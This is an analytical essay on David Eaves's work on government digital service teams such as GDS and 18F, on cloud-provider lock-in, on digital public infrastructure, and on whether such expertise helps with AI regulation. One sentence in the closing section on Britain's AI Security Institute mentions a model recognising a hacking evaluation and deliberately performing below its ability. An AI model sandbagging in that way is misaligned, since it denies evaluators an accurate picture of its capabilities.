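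GOV.UK Notify is a successful example. GDS created it so that any public body could send people emails, texts and letters about matters such as passport applications. Murdoch's *What we blogged about in March 2017* (2017) reports that Notify had sent 3.5 million messages for 32 services when GDS opened it to everyone that month. Canada later adapted it for its own departments. Public Digital's *The international reach of UK's Notify service* (2023) says this saved Canada millions of dollars and years of effort, but former GDS leaders founded the consultancy, and it has an interest in presenting Notify as a success.

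Unlike 18F, which relied on cost recovery, GDS pays for the Notify platform centrally. Emails are free to send, and services pay for letters and for texts beyond a free allowance. A small team can therefore try Notify without finding a budget or running a procurement. This matters because a shared component is worth little until many services use it, and a fee that covered its full cost would be highest at the start, when few users share it.

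GOV.UK Verify, GDS's attempt at a shared identity check, failed despite central funding. GDS expected 25 million users by 2020, but the National Audit Office counted 3.6 million in early 2019. Sending a text message works the same way for every department, while proving someone's identity depends on what records exist about them and how much risk a service can accept. Sharing a service can also spread its failures. When Phoenix, a shared pay system, broke, it affected dozens of departments at once.

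A government can also share code without sharing a running system, as Alberta did with its Covid-19 questionnaire. Eaves and Loosemore report that posting the code publicly also brought useful suggestions from outside developers, and several large companies adapted it for their employees. Although they mostly stress speed, the case doesn't show that sharing made Ontario faster. Ontario took three days with Alberta's code, no fewer than Alberta had needed to build the tool from nothing. Ontario may still have gained in quality or had more time for its users.

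Eaves's other cases have a similar weakness. He learns about these teams by teaching them and bringing them together, so he mostly hears from teams that exist and have something to present. To find out what a digital team adds, a researcher would have to compare agencies that got one with similar agencies that didn't, ideally choosing at random which got one first. Otherwise a good result might come from an unusually capable minister or an easy problem. 18F worked only with agencies that had asked for help, so even comparing its clients with other agencies would be misleading.

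### Why the teams are fragile

On 12 August 2016, Eaves (2016) declared in *The Empire Strikes Back* that GDS was dead. He expected it to survive in some form but thought it had lost its culture, power and mandate. He argued that this happened because GDS had taken control of IT from the departments, which resented losing budget and autonomy to "a group of IT geeks". In his account, senior officials, who had far more power, fought back once they understood how far GDS's plans went. Eaves advised teams in other countries to strengthen their political cover or make allies among senior officials. He also suspected that senior officials were already organising across borders against teams like GDS, but he gave no evidence.

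Margetts (2016), in *Back to the bad old days*, described the same trouble, reporting that GDS had lost its leadership three times and that the largest departments were reasserting themselves. In the copy on the University of Sydney website, she recalls that she was sceptical at first because Britain had already gone through an Office of the e-Envoy, an E-government Unit and Directgov since 1999. She calls the £1.7 billion of savings that David Cameron credited to GDS "claimed". Trimming (2016), in *Ignore the doom-mongers. The Government Digital Service is evolving, not retreating*, thought the new leadership could replace confrontation with collaboration.

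If Eaves meant that GDS would stop making useful things, he was wrong. Seven months after his obituary for the team, it opened Notify to the whole public sector. In July 2024 a new government merged GDS with two other central teams and moved it to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In March 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government had launched a GOV.UK app and that 13.2 million people had proved their identity online, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2026).

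He was more accurate about GDS's power to change the rest of government. An official review in January 2025 found that almost half of public services were still not digital and that satisfaction with them had fallen over the past decade, according to Government Transformation's *Government's digital deficit revealed*. A stronger GDS might have done better, but nobody can tell how much better.

Reorganisation has since become a problem of its own. In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that delays from the 2024 move, along with shifting priorities, had "hamstrung" the government's digital plans. Trendall (2026) reports in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* that the MPs thought GDS belonged in the Cabinet Office but that moving it back was unrealistic. Seven weeks later the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished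 DSIT, GDS's parent department. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), GDS moves to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), and the Cabinet Office takes over AI adoption across the civil service. A staff chart that DCMS (2026) gave Parliament in September shows GDS still there, with one director-general for its products and another for digital transformation.

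The American teams came to a more abrupt end. After Donald Trump's first election, in 2016, Eaves urged their staff and Republicans to find a way to talk, and pointed out that GDS began as an alliance between a Conservative minister and a group of liberal technologists. His Republican contacts expected no change for about a year, and both teams survived that presidency. In January 2025, at the start of his second term, Trump turned the US Digital Service into the home of DOGE. The following month 21 of its staff resigned together, refusing to use their skills to compromise government systems. GSA closed 18F on 1 March.

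Eaves thinks politics explains 18F's closure better than any assessment of its work. Elon Musk, who led DOGE, had treated 18F as full of left-wing activists, a description Eaves calls unfair. Earlier opposition had also made the team easier to close. Contractors disliked 18F because its success might encourage governments to build more for themselves, and Hartley admits that it also met resistance within GSA. Neither funding model protected its team, as the team that relied on the White House and the team that charged fees fell within six weeks of each other.

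### What the critics say

The Federation of American Scientists is a sympathetic critic of these teams, as many of the people it consulted had worked in them. The summary of its project, *Building Better Digital Service Teams, Initiatives, and Results* (Vinton, Savaiano and Sigelmann, 2026), concludes that the field has no agreed theory of how its work improves people's lives and has struggled to grow. It also finds that governments came to treat having a digital team as a success in itself. A talented team would produce something good and win over a few allies, while the rest of the agency carried on as before. The teams also had no common standard of quality, so they were in effect judging their own work.

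18F's staffing illustrates the problem of growth. In 2016 it had filled 93% of its positions with temporary appointments, most of which could last no more than four years. This let 18F hire engineers quickly without fixing the ordinary hiring system, but it would keep losing knowledge as people left.

Amanda Clarke, who studies public administration at Carleton University in Ottawa, has raised related concerns in her comparative research on what she calls digital government units. She describes a model of central teams, agile methods and user-centred design that governments have copied from one another. She also describes a recurring conflict between the centre, which wants to set standards, and departments that want to run their own services.

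Eaves accepts much of this criticism. He told the podcast's host that a team with special freedoms and a lot of attention can look like a criticism of everyone else, including people doing good work with fewer resources, and that its members have to work harder at being humble. If he could change one thing about 18F's approach, he would reform hiring so that agencies everywhere could bring in such people. He answers the charge of isolated successes by arguing that teams can move from giving advice to providing infrastructure, because a tool like Cloud.gov can help agencies that the team never visits. This is the closest he comes to a theory of how these teams change government, though it explains how tools spread better than how institutions change.

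The Federation's main remedy is permanent teams, each organised around a service such as renewing a passport, with one person responsible for the whole service. It argues that such a team is harder to disband because the service has to continue. Its best American example is Direct File, the free tax-filing website that 18F helped the Internal Revenue Service to create. But the tax agency dropped Direct File after the 2025 filing season, even though people still had to file their taxes, and the government went back to leaving the software to private companies.

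The Federation would also give a central digital department "muscular authorities" to enforce standards, including the power to stop an agency from launching a bad service. Eaves and Hartley think forcing agencies to comply rarely works and uses up political capital, and GDS's experience in 2016 lends their view some support. But 18F couldn't force agencies to do anything, so it never reached those that didn't want help, some of which probably needed it most.

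## Technical expertise as a condition for using and regulating new technology

Eaves thinks skilled staff also give a government more influence over the companies that make its technology. This takes three different abilities. Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI assistant to answer claimants' questions. To use it well, the agency needs staff who can check its answers, connect it to old benefit records and decide when a human should take over. To shape the market, the government needs staff who know what makes a supplier hard to leave and can write contracts that prevent it. To regulate the assistant's maker, it needs staff who can work out what the company's AI model could do for any user, including people who will never deal with the agency.

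Eaves has written a little about using AI and a great deal about shaping markets. He connects state capacity to control over technology companies mainly through purchasing and standards. In his articles on cloud computing and on AI in public services, he doesn't explain how a government should test an AI model or supervise its maker.

### Fast following

Eaves thinks governments should be "fast followers" on AI, as on other new technology, staying a few years behind private firms. He told the Canada School of Public Service that he doesn't want governments spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to find out where AI might be useful. He calls losing the public's trust "existential" for a government. He expects AI to matter a great deal in the long run but is much less sure about the next few years, especially in government.

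*Interactions Between Artificial Intelligence and Digital Public Infrastructure* (Nagar and Eaves, 2024) describes some of the decisions a follower would still have to make. Sarosh Nagar drafted the paper and Eaves revised it. They point out that a government pays for computing every time someone uses an AI model, and that models which reason at length before answering cost more per question. Over a whole country the bill could be very large, so officials should work out which tasks a smaller, cheaper model can do. They also need to know whether the model will work with the government's old software, which may need expensive changes first. A supplier can advise on both questions, but it has a financial interest in what the government decides.

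The paper's own examples suggest that governments can't always wait for private firms. India is building Bhashini, a translation system for its many languages, and asks volunteers to transcribe speech and check translations where data is scarce. Companies have little reason to perfect translation for a small language whose speakers are poor, so governments may never have a proven commercial practice to copy. Denmark already had a chatbot, Muni, that helped residents of 37 municipalities find public services.

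The speed of AI progress is a bigger problem for the advice. In December 2024, Nagar and Eaves used OpenAI's o1 as their example of an advanced model. Two years later, companies had replaced it several times, and AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A government that waited three years for firms to settle on the best way to use o1 would be copying a solution to an outdated problem. A benefits agency also can't decide when fraudsters will start using AI against it.

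Some practices remain useful when the models change, though. An agency should test an assistant on old cases before launch, keep a record of what the assistant tells people and give them a way to reach a human. Eaves's advice works well for these practices but less well for deciding which jobs to give to AI, since the answer may change every few months.

A follower also needs enough expertise to recognise good practice, and may not gain it by watching others. In *Harnessing AI to improve government services and customer experience*, Pahlka accepts that badly applied AI could make services worse, but thinks people waiting for a tax refund or an unemployment cheque need something to change. She argues that AI will help only if governments "finally commit to the hard work of building digital capacity". Eaves made a similar point about software when he said that governments should build some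 things themselves so that their staff can judge suppliers. The same reasoning suggests trying AI early and on a small scale. Five engineers testing several models on last year's anonymised enquiries would cost far less than the sums that worry Eaves, and the agency would then have staff who could advise it on suppliers' offers.

### Making cloud computing interchangeable

Eaves's most developed argument about technology companies concerns cloud computing, in which customers rent storage and processing power in someone else's data centres. Most AI services also run in the cloud. In *The Path to a Sovereign Tech Stack*, Eaves (2025) traces the difficulty of switching providers to the industry's first few years. Amazon launched a storage service called S3 in 2006. Microsoft entered the market two years later with its own incompatible system, and each big provider has since developed its own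 system. A customer that wants to switch has to reorganise data and rewrite code, and may also need to retrain its engineers, because an expert in Google's cloud is not an expert in Amazon's.

The providers also sell platform services, ready-made parts for building applications, which make leaving even harder. Eaves advised a government agency that tried to avoid vendor lock-in by using Amazon only for storage and processing. For each new project, its staff could write a feature themselves at great expense or use Amazon's version for much less. He says the financial logic was "irresistible", but each time the agency chose Amazon's version, Amazon became harder to leave.

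His remedy is to make the cloud more like electricity, which customers can buy from different companies without changing their appliances. He proposes two ways to start:

- **Storage:** governments would buy only from cloud providers that offer storage compatible with S3, as many smaller ones already do. Microsoft could keep its own system as long as it offered a compatible one as well.
- **Platform services:** governments would agree on open versions of the parts that public services need, which could run on any provider's cloud. He suggests starting with existing ones such as Britain's Notify and India's Digit. South Africa used open platforms of this kind to build its MyMzansi app in weeks rather than years.

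The storage rule would be easier to introduce, but it wouldn't have helped the agency Eaves advised, which was drawn in through platform services. The second proposal deals with that problem but requires much more of governments, because somebody has to maintain the open services, fix their security faults and keep them good enough that project teams don't go back to Amazon's. He admits that governments have few models for managing important software together.

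Eaves takes encouragement from the history of railways. British lines had different track widths, or gauges, and goods had to change trains where the gauges met. In 1846 Parliament required new railways to use the most common gauge. In the United States, the Pacific Railroad Act of 1863 set a standard gauge for federally funded lines, and in 1886 southern railways converted 14,000 miles of track in about 36 hours. The American case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the conversion came 23 years after the Act, and the southern railways could have converted simply to exchange traffic with northern lines.

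Eaves's modern example is JEDI, a $10 billion cloud contract that the Pentagon planned in the late 2010s. Suppliers could bid together if their services worked with each other. If a single company won, he argues, its rivals would have had to become compatible with it to get military work later. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021, and Eaves blames lawsuits, lobbying and a change of president for its failure. Because the contract was cancelled before it could have this effect, nobody knows whether rivals would have adapted or decided that the winner had locked in the Pentagon for good. A company's private system becomes a useful standard only if its competitors can copy it, and a buyer would need good engineers and lawyers to make sure of that.

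Eaves writes that regulation alone can't make clouds interchangeable. The European Union is relying on it more heavily. Its Data Act requires providers to remove obstacles to switching and, after a transition period, to let customers switch free of charge. The OECD (2025) described these measures as "largely untested". Eaves complains that the law has no government purchasing behind it and doesn't adopt a standard that people already use. But a large provider can ignore a small government's purchasing conditions and lose little business, so he wants several governments to set the same ones. He makes the same case for NATO members in *NATO's Military Cloud Infrastructure at Risk Without Shared Standards*.

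### What counts as infrastructure

The comparison with electricity comes from his work on digital public infrastructure, meaning widely shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange that are governed in the public interest. He told the Canada School of Public Service that a system becomes infrastructure when it has a common standard and there is a public bargain with its owner. A road built extra wide for a mine's giant trucks fails the first condition, because it doesn't connect with the roads everyone else uses. The bargain is needed because the owner could otherwise charge almost anything. A private electricity company, for example, may get a guaranteed profit, but it has to connect remote communities and can't cut people off as soon as they miss a bill.

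In *Digital Infrastructure*, Coyle, Eaves and Vasconcellos (2026) urge finance ministries to think about core digital systems the way they think about roads and power grids. The comparison extends Eaves's case for shared components, since no government would build a dozen roads between the same two places. Using minimal criteria, Eaves's project to map these systems counts 64 countries with something like a public digital identity system, 97 with one for payments and 103 with one for data exchange.

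Eaves, Mazzucato and Vasconcellos, in *Digital public infrastructure and public value*, argue that governments should not only regulate such systems but also help create and govern them for the common good. Doing so would give governments more direct control than a rule about storage. If a citizen can prove her identity only through Apple or Google, the company could shut her out of services that it doesn't run. A public alternative would remove that risk but give the state the same power.

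### The case for domestic providers

In 2026 Eaves and Curtis McCord, a policy analyst at the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, published *Parting Clouds*, a report on Canada's cloud market. They found that three American companies hold 85% of it. According to Global News' *3 U.S. tech firms own 85% of Canada's cloud market, report says* (2026), Amazon has 42%, Microsoft 31% and Google 12%, while together they hold 66% worldwide. The federal government has spent almost C$1.3 billion on American cloud services since 2021. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada’s AI cloud dependence continues to grow* (2026) reports a warning that wider use of AI could deepen the dependence.

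A large market share doesn't prove that customers are trapped. Eaves and McCord themselves say that no other kind of provider currently matches the big three for global reach and range of services, which is a good reason to choose them. Measuring lock-in would require knowing how many customers wanted to leave and what stopped them.

Many governments would rather reduce their dependence by supporting their own providers. Their main worry is that Washington could order an American company to cut them off. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, quotes the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen, who wants to make sure "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. American firms now sell "sovereign" clouds to calm such fears, but Clingendael's *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026) argues that these services don't resolve concerns about confidentiality or continuity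 of service. Canada is putting $2 billion into domestic computing for AI. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Canada’s AI Coordination Gap* explains that otherwise Canadian firms would train their models abroad and sensitive applications would run outside Canadian jurisdiction. Even Mazzucato, Eaves's co-author, has proposed a publicly governed "EuroStack" that would include cloud computing, chips and AI.

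Eaves thinks making providers interchangeable matters more than building domestic capacity, though he says he isn't opposed to the latter. He argues that a national champion that is just as hard to leave as a foreign provider may protect a country from a foreign kill switch, but acts as a tax on every business that has to use it. He and McCord call this a "maplewashed" dependency. He also warns against keeping all of a country's data at home. South Korea may have permanently lost 858 terabytes of government data because its own cloud lacked working backups, and Ukraine and Estonia decided that some of their data would be safer abroad.

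Compatibility between providers addresses high prices well but protects less against the kill switch. If Washington ordered all three American companies to stop serving Canada, being able to switch easily from Amazon to Microsoft wouldn't help. Canada would need a provider outside American control, with enough capacity for its most important services and recent copies of their data. Compatibility would make the move to that provider much faster, so the two policies work best together, but for a hospital's patient records, having the alternative provider is the first priority.

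### Teaching officials enough to judge

All of this requires officials who understand what they are buying. Eaves co-founded Teaching Public Service in the Digital Age to help universities train them. It offers an open-source syllabus covering the "minimum viable knowledge" that public servants need, so professors of public administration don't have to design a technology course from scratch. Hundreds of faculty use it, according to the biographical note to Eaves and Hartley's article. This suggests there is demand, but not whether their students make better decisions.

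A randomised trial in Brazil could help answer that. Eaves trained ten Brazilian experts to teach the digital government course he had taught at Harvard and University College London. By the end of 2025 they had taught a first group of about 500 public servants, and a second group was due to take the course in 2026. Because the public servants were assigned to the groups at random, a difference between the groups before the second takes the course can be attributed to the training. Eaves is running the trial with Christian Schuster of Oxford, Maria Alexandra Cunha of the Brazilian university FGV and Kim Mikkelsen of Roskilde University. He believes it is the largest of its kind.

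In his end-of-year account, Eaves describes the outcome being measured only as the trainees' "effectiveness" and reports no results. The choice of measure will matter a lot, because officials might score higher on a test about agile development and then return to offices where nobody lets them use it. Managers' ratings or the quality of services would be more convincing, though harder to collect. The design also leaves little time to look for lasting effects, because the untrained comparison group disappears once its members take the course.

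### From public services to AI regulation

Even a successful result in Brazil wouldn't show that the trainees could regulate an AI company. Public Digital, the consultancy where Eaves's co-author Mike Bracken works, comes closer to linking technical expertise with regulation. Its *The UK needs to understand digital sovereignty* (2025) argues that after decades of outsourcing Britain risks losing control over policymaking to international platforms. This could happen because a ministry with no technical staff has to rely on companies to tell it which rules are feasible, just as a weak buyer relies on them to say what a system should cost.

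Governments can use purchasing to do some of what regulation does. For example, a government could refuse to buy any AI model unless its maker hands over safety test results. But a maker that refuses can still sell the model to everyone else, and the public will face the same risks. Eaves allows for this when he says that governments should tame the big cloud companies with inducements where possible "and laws where necessary".

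Britain's AI Security Institute is a useful test of how far the skills carry over, though Eaves does not make the comparison himself. The government set up the institute in 2023 to evaluate advanced AI models, and recruited some of its staff from leading AI companies. To find out whether a model could help someone break into a computer network, evaluators can give it a hacker's tools, set it increasingly hard tasks and count how many it completes. A poor result may mean that the model is harmless, that the evaluators gave it the wrong tools or too few attempts, or that it recognised the test and deliberately performed below its ability.

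A team improving an online passport form has an easier job. It can watch people fill in the form, see that half give up on the third page, change the page and watch again. Designers who excel at this would have little idea how to test a model for hacking ability. Regulators, in turn, may lack the skills to design a service. The American transport regulators needed 18F's help to build one that companies would choose to use. The institute and the Government Digital Service remained separate organisations with different staff even while they belonged to the same British department.

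Digital service teams and AI evaluators both need engineers who can build things, and both have to recruit them into a civil service that usually pays less than technology companies. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote its own testing software, Inspect, and published the code, much as 18F did with its tools. A government that has already learned to hire and keep technologists for its public services should find it easier to set up an AI evaluator, even if it has to hire different people.

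Expertise alone doesn't give an evaluator power over a company. AI developers let the institute test their models by voluntary agreement, and the institute began without legal authority to stop a release. The executives in charge of Phoenix launched it despite many warnings. So if an evaluator finds a model dangerous and its developer wants to release it, someone in government needs the legal power to stop the release.
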